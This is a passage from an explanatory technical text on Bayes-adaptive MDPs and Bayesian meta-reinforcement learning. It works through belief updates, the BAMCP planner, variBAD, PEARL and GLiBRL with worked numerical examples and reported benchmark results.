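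Two MIT theses then applied Bayesian methods to Markov decision processes. The first was Silver's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). The second, Martin's 1965 thesis, became the book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which later papers often cite as the origin of the model. In the 1990s, Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* used the word "hyperstate" for Bellman and Kalaba's pair. The model's current name appears in the title of Duff's 2002 thesis, *Optimal learning: Computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*.

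### The hyper-state and its Bellman equation

A hyper-state is a pair (s, b), where s is the observed state and b is the belief over hidden parameters. When the agent takes an action, the hyper-state changes in two steps. First, the next state s′ occurs with the probability that the agent expects, given its belief:

P(s′ | s, b, a) = average over θ ~ b of T(s′ | s, a, θ)

Bayes' rule then deterministically computes a new belief, b′, from b, s, a and s′.

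For example, the robot with the unfamiliar bat can work out both possible new beliefs before it makes a test push. A slow movement would leave it 63% sure that the bat is heavy, and a fast one about 10% sure. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 30%, the robot's current belief. It therefore expects the push to make it more certain, but can't predict whether the bat will seem more or less likely to be heavy.

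The reward is the same as before, R(s, a). If the reward also depends on θ, the agent uses its average under the belief, and each reward it receives becomes further evidence for the update. The value of a hyper-state, meaning the highest expected return that the agent can get from there, satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no separate term for exploration. Information is valuable only because a better belief b′ leads to better decisions later, which raises V(s′, b′).

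The agent knows every term in the equation, including the probabilities, which come from its own belief. It therefore has a known but much larger MDP to solve in place of the unknown one. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) explains that the best action generally depends on the agent's whole history in the original MDP, but only on the current hyper-state in the larger one. In principle, Bellman's backward recursion can find the best action for each hyper-state.

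A hidden-parameter MDP already has everything needed to define a Bayes-adaptive MDP, including a transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) and a prior P_Θ. The first hyper-state is the starting state paired with that prior, and the belief is always a distribution over θ. In the one-weight model from the previous section, P and h describe the belief completely, so the hyper-state is the bat's state plus these two numbers.

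Much of the earlier literature instead assumes that every transition probability is a separate unknown. In an MDP with finitely many states, the belief is then a table of counts. The agent adds one to the relevant count after each transition, and the expected probability of a next state is its share of the counts for that state and action. With 100 states and four actions, the table has 40,000 entries, and what happens in one state gives no evidence about any other. When the belief is over a few hidden parameters, one transition can improve the agent's predictions in every state.

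In some Bayes-adaptive MDPs, the state consists only of the agent's belief. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP to divide a language model's attempts among training questions. The model's chance of solving each question is unknown and changes during training. The state contains two numbers per question, which describe the belief about that chance.

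### Eight rooms and a map

In a small invented example, one of eight rooms gives a reward of 1 each time the agent visits it, and the other seven give none. At first, the agent considers each room equally likely to be the rewarding one. It has eight steps, without discounting. At each step it can visit any room or read a map, which gives no reward but shows which room is the rewarding one.

Reading the map first takes one step and earns 7, compared with 8 for an agent that knows the room from the start. No other policy earns more on average for an agent that starts without knowing the room, so reading the map first is Bayes-optimal.

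The Bellman equation is short here because the belief comes down to one number: how many rooms could still be the right one. With k rooms left and n steps to go,

V(k, n) = max of [n − 1] and [n/k + (k − 1)/k × V(k − 1, n − 1)].

The agent can either read the map or visit one of the k rooms, which is right with probability 1/k. If the room is right, the agent stays there and earns n. Otherwise it rules the room out and has one fewer step. When only one room is left, the agent earns n.

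| Rooms | Steps left | Read the map | Visit a room, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

With two rooms, guessing is better than reading the map. Reading the map always takes one extra step, while a guess wastes a step only if it is wrong, and a wrong guess tells the agent that the other room is the right one. With three rooms the options are equally good, and with four or more the map is better. With eight rooms and only one step left, the agent should guess again, because it would have no time to use what it learned from the map. How much the agent should explore therefore depends on how uncertain it is and how much time remains.

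Posterior sampling is a popular shortcut. The agent draws one environment from its belief, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In slot-machine problems, this is also called Thompson sampling. Suppose the agent draws a new environment at every step. Each environment it draws specifies which room pays, so the agent goes straight to that room and never reads the map. It is equally likely to find the right room on its first, second, … or eighth visit, earning 8, 7, … or 1 respectively, for an average of 4.5.

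Drawing less often makes this worse. If the agent draws once at the start of each eight-step episode and stays with that room, it earns on average only 1 in the first episode, 2 in the second, and so on up to 8 in the eighth.

The example is unfavorable to posterior sampling because the most informative action earns nothing. With slot machines, each play earns money and provides evidence. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof by Guha and Munagala that, with two machines, posterior sampling picks the worse one at most twice as often as the best possible policy does, on average over the prior. No such guarantee can cover problems like the rooms, where the agent must give up reward to learn.

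Another shortcut is to average the possible environments into one and plan for that, with the belief held fixed. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this "mean MDP" as simple but effective. In the rooms example, every room then appears to give 1/8 per visit and the map appears worthless, so this agent also averages 4.5. But it does much worse if the building has a ninth room that always gives 0.2. This is more than 1/8, so the agent goes there, learns nothing about the other rooms, and stays for all eight steps, earning 1.6. Posterior sampling still averages 4.5, and the Bayes-optimal agent still earns 7. Duff and Barto describe the same weakness, noting that if a very good policy looks bad at first, an agent that plans with averages may never collect the evidence that it is good.

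### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The rooms are easy to solve because 64 combinations of k and n cover every case. Most problems have far too many hyper-states, for two reasons.

One difficulty is that beliefs are continuous. Even with only two kinds of bat, the probability that the agent has one kind can be any number between 0 and 1, and the value function must assign a value to each. If θ is itself continuous, like a mass, the belief is a whole probability curve, which a few numbers may not be enough to describe.

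The other difficulty is the number of possible histories. An agent that plans from one starting belief needs to consider only the beliefs it could reach, but each combination of action and outcome creates a new branch. With five actions and ten possible next states, every step multiplies the number of histories by 50, so looking ten steps ahead means considering almost 10¹⁷ of them. Bellman called this the "problem of the expanding grid".

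Some histories lead to the same belief, such as ruling out the same two rooms in a different order. Merging these histories shrinks the search, but rarely enough to make it practical. A planner can also discard branches without exploring them. An early paper, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, did this by calculating an upper limit on the return from the most favourable transition probabilities and a lower limit from the least favourable ones. Duff's thesis instead used simulation and function approximation, and later planners have mostly done the same.

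### Planning with simulated futures

The best-known planner of this kind is Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012. It plans only for the hyper-state the agent is currently in. Before each real action, it runs many simulations and stores the results in a tree in which every node stands for one possible history. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The planner draws one environment from the current belief.
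2. Starting from the present, it follows the tree, choosing actions by a rule described below and letting the drawn environment determine what happens next.
3. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds a node and continues with a simpler policy until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
4. It adds the resulting return to the average for every action it took along the way.

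At each node, the rule selects the action with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N ÷ Nₐ).

Q is the average return so far from that action at that node, N is the number of simulated visits to the node, Nₐ is the number of those visits that chose the action, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the planner has seldom tried, so simulations concentrate on promising branches without abandoning the others. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root of the tree, observes the real outcome, and updates its belief once.

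The planner never updates the belief inside the tree, although the hyper-state is supposed to change after every step. It can skip these updates because of a technique that Guez and colleagues call root sampling. In the bat example, each simulation draws a bat from the robot's original belief, so out of 1,000 simulations, about 700 draw a light bat and 300 a heavy one. If all of them begin with a test push, about 140 of the light bats and 240 of the heavy ones move slowly. The node for "pushed, moved slowly" therefore receives about 380 simulations, and 240 of them, or 63%, have a heavy bat, which is the same figure Bayes' rule gives. Sorting the simulations by outcome leaves the correct mixture of light and heavy bats at every node.

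This only works if the planner ignores which environment it has drawn when it chooses an action. Posterior sampling also draws an environment from the belief, but it then picks the best action for that environment. In the rooms example, a BAMCP simulation that has drawn room 3 cannot use that fact to choose room 3, because all simulations share the same averages at the root. After the map is read, the tree has a separate node for each result, so simulations can choose the room the map shows, and the planner can find that reading the map is useful.

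With enough simulations, BAMCP's values come as close as desired to those of the Bayes-optimal policy. The proof gives no useful limit on how many simulations this takes, and Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search can go wrong for a long time if the best policy lies in a part of the tree that otherwise looks poor. They tested the planner on a choice between a known and an unknown slot machine, where exact answers exist. It converged slowly when the two machines were almost equally good. In one such case their values were 10.088 and 10.084, so a wrong choice would have reduced the expected reward very little.

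They also compared BAMCP with other Bayesian planners on four standard problems, with 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The scores below are total rewards, and the last column gives the best result from the three other planners they ran themselves.

| Problem | BAMCP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 386.0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 21.8 |
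| Maze with three flags, 264 states | 965.2 | 671.3 |

BAMCP's lead was negligible on the smallest problem and large on the two biggest. On the first two problems, the best rival was a method that plans with the mean MDP and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It needed a different bonus for each problem, while BAMCP used the same settings throughout. The only comparable score for posterior sampling, from an earlier paper, is 377 on the double loop. That is about 3% below BAMCP's score, so the gap is not as large on every problem as in the rooms example.

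BAMCP can also save time by sampling only the parts of an environment that a simulation visits. This made it 35 times faster in the maze, and it is essential in an infinite environment. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on an infinite grid in which every row and column has its own hidden parameter. The chance of finding a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters, so one visit gives evidence about the whole row and column. The belief has no exact formula here, so a planner that updated it at every node would need a slow approximation each time. BAMCP runs the approximation only at the root. Its score rose with more planning time.

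*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends this method to continuous states and to tasks with rules about what the agent must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. A simulation ends immediately with a value of zero if a rule can no longer be satisfied.

### An exact belief over hidden parameters

BAMCP needs a belief from which it can sample environments. When a few hidden parameters θ affect every transition, agents usually approximate this belief with a set of weighted samples, called particles. The agent draws perhaps 100 values of θ from the prior at the start, then changes only their weights. If none of them is close to the true value, no amount of evidence can correct this. The number of particles needed to cover the possible values equally well also grows exponentially with the number of hidden parameters.

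*Planning with Hidden Parameter Polynomial MDPs* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) avoids particles by restricting how θ can affect the dynamics. Each hidden parameter lies between 0 and 1, and every transition probability is a polynomial in the parameters, a sum of terms such as 0.3θ₁ or 0.18θ₁θ₂. If the prior is also a polynomial, Bayes' rule multiplies two polynomials, so the belief is always a polynomial with an exact formula.

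Their main example is an underwater glider. It has a forecast of the currents but doesn't know how strongly they will push it. One hidden parameter, θ_h, sets the effect of east–west currents, and another, θ_v, the effect of north–south ones. In one place in the example, a glider that tries to move west stays where it is with probability

0.3θ_h × (1 − 0.6θ_v).

Suppose the glider starts with a uniform prior, so that its estimate of each parameter is 0.5, and then stays where it is. The new belief is the expression above divided by 0.105, its average over all values of θ_h and θ_v, so that it integrates to 1. The estimate of θ_h rises to 0.67, because a strong east–west effect would explain why the glider didn't move. The estimate of θ_v falls to 0.43, because a strong north–south effect would probably have carried it sideways.

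Costen and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 17 × 13 grid with real forecasts of ocean currents. All the agents planned with BAMCP for 90 seconds per step and differed only in how they represented the belief. The glider with the polynomial belief reached its goal in all 100 runs, at an average cost of 17.6. With particles, it failed to arrive within 75 steps in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the number of particles and whether the agent could move them during a run. The lowest average cost with particles was 37.5, which appears to exclude the failed runs.

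The difference is large, but it doesn't confirm the argument about exponential growth, since the glider has only two hidden parameters. Costen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the transition probabilities, which changed considerably with a small error in θ. On a simpler 5 × 5 grid, a well-chosen number of movable particles did about as well as the polynomial. Too few particles covered the possibilities badly, and too many left the planner less time for simulations than it needed.

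The polynomial also gains terms with every observation. In the glider test, Costen and colleagues periodically replaced it with a simpler one, of degree 12 at most, so the belief was no longer exact. For many systems, an engineer can't write the transition probabilities as polynomials.

The alternative is to learn an approximate belief, as variBAD and similar methods do with neural networks. *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (de Vries, 2026) combines a learned belief with a planner that simulates many futures in parallel and regularly replaces the poor ones with copies of the better ones. This suits graphics processors better than growing a search tree. On a function-optimisation problem and a small grid with unknown rewards, the agent needed less data and less time to learn as its planning budget increased.

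### Optimal with respect to the prior

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the prior. An agent following it can do no better than one that knows its environment, and normally does worse (7 against 8 in the rooms). Another policy may also do better in a particular environment. For example, always visiting room 3 earns 8 when room 3 is the right one, but it averages only 1 across all eight possibilities, so it isn't Bayes-optimal.

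If the prior is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies to the environments the agent actually meets. For example, an agent in the building whose ninth room always pays 0.2 might be 99% sure that none of the other eight rooms pays anything. It calculates that reading the map is worth 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 1.4, or about 1.46, and that staying in the ninth room is worth 1.6, so it stays there for all eight steps. If one of the other rooms does pay 1, the agent has missed a return of 7, and it will not discover the mistake, because staying in the ninth room gives it no evidence against the prior.

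Errors in the prior are often less serious than this. On the infinite grid, Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP with a wrong prior that swapped the distributions for rows and columns. The agent collected less reward than it did with the correct prior and the same planner. In a hand-written prior, such errors come from the engineer's assumptions, while in a learned prior they can come from training environments that don't represent the ones the agent will meet.

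## How does a neural network learn to infer the hidden parameters?

Exact belief updates need a formula for how the hidden parameters affect the dynamics. Without one, an agent can learn the dynamics and how to update its belief together, during meta-training. The main tool is an encoder, a neural network that takes the agent's experience so far and outputs a belief over the latent embedding. Fitting a belief to each new environment separately takes repeated optimisation (60 rounds of gradient descent per step for Perez and colleagues' 2018 agent), whereas a trained encoder produces a belief in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because most of the computation happens once, during training.

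*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), short for "variational Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL", combined such an encoder with a policy that acts on the belief.

### An encoder, a decoder and a policy

VariBAD has three networks. The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes the trajectory one step at a time and carries a summary forward. After every step it outputs a Gaussian belief, with a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the embedding. In Zintgraf and colleagues' tests the embedding had five numbers, so ten numbers described each belief.

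The decoder takes a state, an action and an embedding drawn from that belief, and predicts the next state and the reward. All environments share one decoder, just as they share one transition function in a hidden-parameter MDP. The policy uses the current state and the belief to choose an action.

The policy's input is therefore a learned version of the hyper-state. Because it includes the standard deviations, the policy can act differently when the agent is uncertain about its environment than when it is fairly sure. This method, unlike BAMCP, does not search through future beliefs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward over whole episodes that start with the hidden parameters unknown, so exploratory actions become more common if the reward they lead to later outweighs what they give up.

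### The evidence lower bound

The encoder and decoder should assign a high probability to what actually happened. Write τ for the states and rewards of a trajectory and z for the embedding. The actions count as given, since they come from the policy and not from the environment. Under the model,

p(τ) = average over z ~ p(z) of p(τ | z),

where p(z) is the prior. Training should make log p(τ) as large as possible, but the average runs over every possible embedding, each passing through a neural network, and has no formula. Estimating it with random draws from the prior is wasteful because most of them explain the trajectory badly. The solution is to maximise something smaller than log p(τ) that is easy to compute. The derivation has four steps.

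1. Draw z from the encoder's belief q(z) instead of the prior, and correct for the change with a ratio. This leaves the value the same: log p(τ) = log of the average over z ~ q of [p(τ | z) × p(z) ÷ q(z)].
2. Swap the logarithm and the average. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. (For the numbers 1 and 9, the first is log 5 = 1.61 and the second is 1.10.) So log p(τ) is at least the average over z ~ q of log [p(τ | z) × p(z) ÷ q(z)].
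3. Split the log of the product into the average of log p(τ | z) minus the average of log [q(z) ÷ p(z)].
4. Recognise the second average as the KL divergence from q to the prior.

The result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for p(τ)):

ELBO = average over z ~ q of log p(τ | z) − KL(q ‖ p).

This objective has the same form as the one Perez and colleagues use for generalized hidden-parameter MDPs, with a prediction term and a penalty for moving away from the prior, but their agent has to maximise it again in each new environment. The prediction term is a sum over time steps, with one part for the next state and one for the reward at each step.

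The example of the robot with the unfamiliar bat shows how the two terms balance. The robot starts with a 30% belief that the bat is heavy, then pushes once and sees a slow movement. A slow movement has probability 0.8 if the bat is heavy and 0.2 if it is light. The table gives the bound for four beliefs the robot might adopt.

| Belief that the bat is heavy | Prediction term | KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
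| 30% (no change) | −1.194 | 0 | −1.194 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0.087 | −1.003 |
| 63% (Bayes' rule) | −0.734 | 0.234 | −0.968 |
| 100% | −0.223 | 1.204 | −1.427 |

A belief that is certain of the parameter value most likely to produce a slow movement fits the observation best, but the ELBO's penalty for departing that far from the prior is too large. The ELBO is highest at the belief given by Bayes' rule, where it equals log 0.38, the true log probability of a slow movement. Maximising the ELBO can therefore produce the right belief without applying Bayes' rule directly.

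When the embedding is continuous, the computer estimates the averages from random draws. It draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets z = mean + standard deviation × ε. This makes z depend smoothly on the encoder's outputs, so gradient descent can adjust them.

VariBAD's full objective adds the policy's return:

average over environments of [expected return + λ × the sum of ELBO_t over all steps t].

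The weight λ sets how much the model counts relative to the reward. Using a separate bound for each step t trains the encoder to infer from both short and long histories. If episodes are long, a random sample of steps is enough.

### Why the decoder predicts the future

At step t, the encoder receives only the first t steps, but the decoder has to predict the entire trajectory, including later steps. Those later steps are available as targets because training uses recorded trajectories.

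Suppose an agent is searching a grid for a hidden goal and has visited three empty cells. To reconstruct the past, the embedding only has to record that those cells were empty. To predict later rewards, it must also represent how likely the goal is to be in each remaining cell, which is the information the policy needs. Zintgraf and colleagues decode the future so that the encoder learns to make inferences about states the agent hasn't visited.

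The bound is exact only if the belief at step t matches the one that the whole trajectory would justify, but the encoder receives only the trajectory up to step t. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards a compromise between the beliefs that different endings would justify, and this compromise may differ from the exact belief at step t.

The prior p(z) also changes during the episode. It is a standard Gaussian at the first step and the encoder's previous belief at every later step, as in Bayes' rule. The KL term therefore penalizes only the latest change in belief. If the prior stayed fixed at the initial Gaussian, the KL term would penalize the belief's full divergence from that Gaussian at every step, even after 100 informative transitions.

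VariBAD's belief update only approximates Bayes' rule. An exact update multiplies the previous belief by the probability of the newest transition alone, while variBAD's objective scores the whole trajectory again at every step. Some evidence therefore counts more than once, so the learned belief can narrow faster than it should.

### Keeping the policy's gradient out of the encoder

The encoder affects the policy's return as well as the ELBO, so the gradient of the return could also train the encoder. Zintgraf and colleagues found that this was usually unnecessary and blocked that gradient from reaching the encoder. This meant they didn't have to balance two objectives in one network, and the two gradients couldn't conflict in the encoder. Training was also faster because they didn't have to recompute every embedding each time the policy changed. The policy learned only from the latest data,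 as its algorithm required, while the encoder and decoder learned from a larger store of older trajectories.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) gives further reasons not to train the encoder with the policy's gradient. An encoder trained that way may learn embeddings that suit the current policy instead of describing the environment, and its belief may shift towards whatever currently raises the return. Reinforcement learning gradients are also noisy, which would make the encoder's output, and so the policy's input, unstable.

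CRAFT goes further and removes the actions from the encoder's input, so that the belief depends less on who was acting. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, still trains on an ELBO, and keeps the initial Gaussian as the prior throughout. Removing the actions assumes that the sequence of states shows well enough what each action did. This is reasonable for a robot arm whose controller carries out commanded movements well. It would be a poor assumption for the bat, because a hard push on a heavy bat and a gentle push on a light one can produce the same movement.

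After training, variBAD no longer needs the decoder, and its weights stay fixed when it enters a new environment. At each step, the encoder updates the belief and the policy chooses an action, each with a forward pass.

### How close variBAD comes to Bayes-optimal behavior

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, where they could work out the Bayes-optimal policy by hand. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal can be anywhere except near that corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. After 15 steps the agent returns to the corner but the goal doesn't move, so what the agent learned in one episode remains useful in the next.

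A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically. From the second episode on, it does as well on average as an agent that knew the goal's location from the start. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere, so it often crosses cells it has already ruled out. Posterior sampling needed about six episodes to reach the same level, while VariBAD reached it in the third.

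VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal policy in only 4 of 20 training runs. In the others it came very close, but the cells it left to search in the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path from the corner. RL², a recurrent network that adapts without an explicit belief, also came very close but never learned the exact policy in 20 runs. The two differed more clearly when testing continued beyond the four episodes used in training, where RL²'s return dropped but variBAD's did not.

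The decoder also let Zintgraf and colleagues inspect the belief. Its predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in each cell the agent visited. The belief's standard deviations rose slightly until the agent found the goal, then dropped almost to zero. They took the early rise as a sign that a standard Gaussian was not the ideal prior, and suggest learning the prior as well.

The next tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of them, a robot had to run either forwards or backwards without being told which. One test used a two-legged robot and the other a four-legged one. In a third, the two-legged robot had to run at a target speed it wasn't told, and in a fourth, a walking robot had randomised physical parameters. Episodes lasted 200 steps. Only variBAD and RL² adapted during the first episode, and both performed nearly as well as a policy that received a description of the environment.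 VariBAD did better than RL² when the two-legged robot had to find its direction. PEARL performed well only from the third episode, and in the first two its robot could run the wrong way for the whole episode.

The variBAD results are much stronger evidence that an agent can quickly infer a hidden goal than that it can infer a mass or a friction coefficient. In each direction test, the agent only had to tell two environments apart. The dynamics varied only in the walking robot test, where variBAD worked best with a decoder that predicted rewards but not next states. Its performance also declined late in training, so Zintgraf and colleagues used the networks from halfway through.

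PEARL needed far fewer simulated steps to train than variBAD. On the two-legged direction task, training took, by rough estimates, 24 hours for PEARL, 48 for variBAD and 60 for RL².

### PEARL and evidence in any order

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, a method designed to reduce the data needed for meta-training. Its policy learns off-policy, so it can reuse stored transitions collected by earlier versions of itself. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls PEARL a landmark method and a frequent benchmark for others.

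PEARL's encoder processes each transition separately and outputs a Gaussian for it. The belief is the product of these Gaussians:

q(z | all transitions) ∝ product over n of Gaussian(z; meanₙ, varianceₙ).

Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions (1 ÷ variance), and the new mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. If one transition gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.5, the combined belief has a precision of 3 and a mean of 1.67. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result. The earlier two-line update also added something to P and h with every push, but here a network has learned how much to add.

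PEARL's encoder ignores the order of the transitions it receives. In an MDP with a fixed hidden parameter, this loses no information about the parameter, because each transition is separate evidence about it. If the environment also hides part of its state, the order can contain information that the encoder misses.

*Generalised Linear Models in Deep Bayesian RL with Learnable Basis Functions* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) identifies a flaw in PEARL's product. The prior should enter the belief once, however many transitions there are, but the product has no separate place for it. In the earlier one-weight example, the prior had a precision of 4 and each push added 25, giving 29 after one push and 54 after two. To match this with a product, each push would have to contribute 29 if there were one push, 27 if there were two, and just over 25 if there were 100. A network that processes one transition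 at a time cannot adjust its output to the total number. The resulting error becomes negligible with plenty of data, but it is largest in the first few steps, when fast adaptation depends on an accurate belief.

PEARL uses its belief for posterior sampling and draws only one sample per episode, so it could run the wrong way for an entire episode in variBAD's tests. On six families of simulated walking and running robots, Rakelly and colleagues found that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods, and that its final performance was 50% to 100% better on five of the six. But these scores came from episodes after the agent had collected two episodes of data in the new environment.

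Randomness in the embedding was important when rewards were rare. In one test, a point had to find a goal on a semicircle and earned a reward only when it was close to the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes, while a version that output a single embedding instead of a distribution couldn't solve the task. Both versions had received more frequent rewards during meta-training, because learning from rare rewards alone was too hard.

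Rakelly and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the variBAD paper about how to train the encoder. They train PEARL's encoder with the gradient of the critic, a network that predicts the return from a given state and action. This worked better for them than training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards. PEARL's embedding therefore holds whatever helps to predict the return, and it may leave out physical details that don't affect it. Since the two methods also differ in their learning algorithms and in how they use the belief, the results don't settle whether an encoder should be trained with reward-based gradients.

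PEARL trains its policy on the entire store of old transitions but its encoder on recent ones, because in a new environment the encoder will have to interpret data from the current policy. Using old data for both reduced performance significantly. In one running task, replacing the order-independent encoder with a recurrent one slowed training but gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the policy, like the recurrent encoder, had to learn from whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions.

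### Training on the true hidden parameters

Both methods assume that nobody tells the agent the hidden parameters, even in training. This assumption is unnecessary in a simulator, because the program that creates each environment chooses them. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) used this information to train a belief network to predict the true description of the environment, such as the location of the goal, from the trajectory so far. The agent doesn't need the description after training.

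Training on examples that each have a single correct answer does not make the network overconfident, because the true description is an exact random draw from the correct belief, given the trajectory. Root sampling works in BAMCP for the same reason. For example, 63% of simulated bats that move slowly when pushed are heavy, and a network that receives only the information "slow" cannot distinguish them from the light ones. It minimises its average loss, −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, by predicting "heavy" with a probability of 63%. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the correct belief at every step, without the compromise that comes from variBAD's prediction of the future.

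The correct belief doesn't depend on which policy produced the trajectory, so the network can learn from old data. As in variBAD, the policy's gradient doesn't update the belief network. The policy receives the belief network's last hidden layer instead of the predicted description, because that layer holds more information. Giving the policy random samples from the belief worked less well in early experiments.

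Humplik and colleagues tested the method on four control problems with sparse or noisy rewards, including running at an unknown speed and searching for a target. It outperformed every agent that trained without extra information. They also ran PEARL's published code on the semicircle problem. PEARL tried one location per episode until it happened to hit the goal. Their agent swept along as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode and skipped the parts it had already searched, so it adapted much faster. This matches variBAD's gridworld result, although their agent learned its belief through a different kind of training.

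In a harder problem, a rolling ball had to visit tiles on a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order. The agent trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences. The true sequence was the best training target, but weaker information also helped, such as the index of the training environment or the actions of an expert trained on that sequence alone. Even with this many training sequences, the agent did not generalise fully to the others.

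This approach is limited because training requires the true parameter values. A simulator can provide a simulated patient's 22 physiological parameters, but a hospital record doesn't include them. Training also doesn't encourage the network to represent anything missing from the description. If the simulator varies a floor's friction but the description gives only the goal's location, the belief can be exactly right about the goal and contain no information about the friction.

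### Where variational training fails

When true descriptions aren't available, most methods rely on the ELBO, and You and Kurniawati list several ways this can fail. One is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior whatever the agent has experienced. The KL term is then zero, and the decoder's predictions don't depend on the embedding.

The bat example shows why training can end up with a decoder that ignores the embedding. A decoder without an embedding can learn that 38% of bats move slowly when pushed. For a single push, this is as good as perfect inference, because both give a slow movement a probability of 0.38. The embedding helps only when one push has to predict another, and even then a perfect model improves the log probability by only about 0.05, averaged over the possible results of two pushes. Early in training the embedding is mostly noise, so the decoder's predictions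 improve as it relies on the embedding less. Once the decoder ignores the embedding, the encoder gains nothing by departing from the prior. The policy then receives the same belief in every environment, which makes it no better than a policy from domain randomisation.

The amortisation gap is a less severe problem. A single encoder has to produce beliefs for every possible trajectory in one pass, so its belief for a particular trajectory may be worse than the best belief of the same form. In the table above, Bayes' rule gives an ELBO of −0.968. An encoder that output a 50% belief would reach −1.003, and the difference of 0.035 would be its amortisation gap. Optimising the belief afresh at every step reduces this gap but takes more computation. The random draws used to estimate the ELBO also make its gradients noisy.

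These problems matter more for an agent than in many other uses of the technique, because the agent's policy relies on the belief for every decision. But they don't always occur. In the gridworld, VariBAD's belief changed correctly as the agent searched.

### An exact update with learned features

You and Kurniawati avoid the bound altogether by returning to the linear form of the 2013 hidden-parameter model. Their method, GLiBRL, predicts

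next state = φ(s, a) × W + noise.

Here φ is a neural network that turns a state and action into a list of features, and all environments share it. W is a table of weights that differs between environments and serves as the latent embedding. The reward has its own features and weights. The prediction can be a complicated function of the state and action, since φ is a neural network, but it is linear in W. A Gaussian belief about W therefore remains Gaussian after every transition. The update is

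Ξ ← Ξ + CᵀC

M ← (new Ξ)⁻¹ × (CᵀS′ + old Ξ × M)

where M is the mean of the belief, Ξ is its precision relative to the noise, C holds the features of the newly observed transitions, and S′ holds the next states. Apart from the scaling by the noise, this is the two-line update of the 2013 model, with Ξ in the role of P and Ξ × M in the role of h. The agent doesn't need to know the size of the noise either, because it keeps a second exact belief about that.

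The linear form also gives an exact formula for p(τ), which the ELBO only bounds from below, so gradient descent can train φ on log p(τ) directly. There is no encoder, so there is no amortisation gap, and the belief responds to every transition whose features are not zero. Because CᵀC and CᵀS′ are sums over transitions, the order of the transitions doesn't matter, and the prior enters only once, which removes the flaw in PEARL's product.

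Unlike the 2013 model, GLiBRL needs no support points and also learns the reward function. But its update is exact only for the linear model with the learned features, so if φ is inaccurate or the true noise isn't Gaussian, the belief can be precise but wrong. Killian and colleagues' objection to weighted sums also applies, because a linear model may need many weights where a nonlinear one needs few. GLiBRL used 16 features for the dynamics and 256 for the reward on the robot-arm tasks described below, while VariBAD's embedding had five numbers in its original tests.

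### GLiBRL's results

In the revised 2026 version of their paper, You and Kurniawati measure first-episode adaptation throughout. They tested GLiBRL on three MuJoCo problems, two with a hidden running direction and one with a hidden speed. After 1 million training steps, it matched or outperformed variBAD, RL² and a transformer-based method, scoring up to 1.5 times as much, although all three had trained for 10 million steps. It scored up to 1.8 times as much as PEARL, which had also trained for 1 million steps.

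The comparison with variBAD does not isolate the effect of GLiBRL's exact update, because GLiBRL also used an off-policy algorithm, which generally needs less data, and variBAD did not. You and Kurniawati argue that the ability to use off-policy learning is itself an advantage of the exact update, since recurrent encoders are hard to combine with it. PEARL used the same algorithm as GLiBRL, which removes that difference, but PEARL was not designed to do well in its first episode. Only the reward varied in these problems, so GLiBRL did not have to infer any dynamics.

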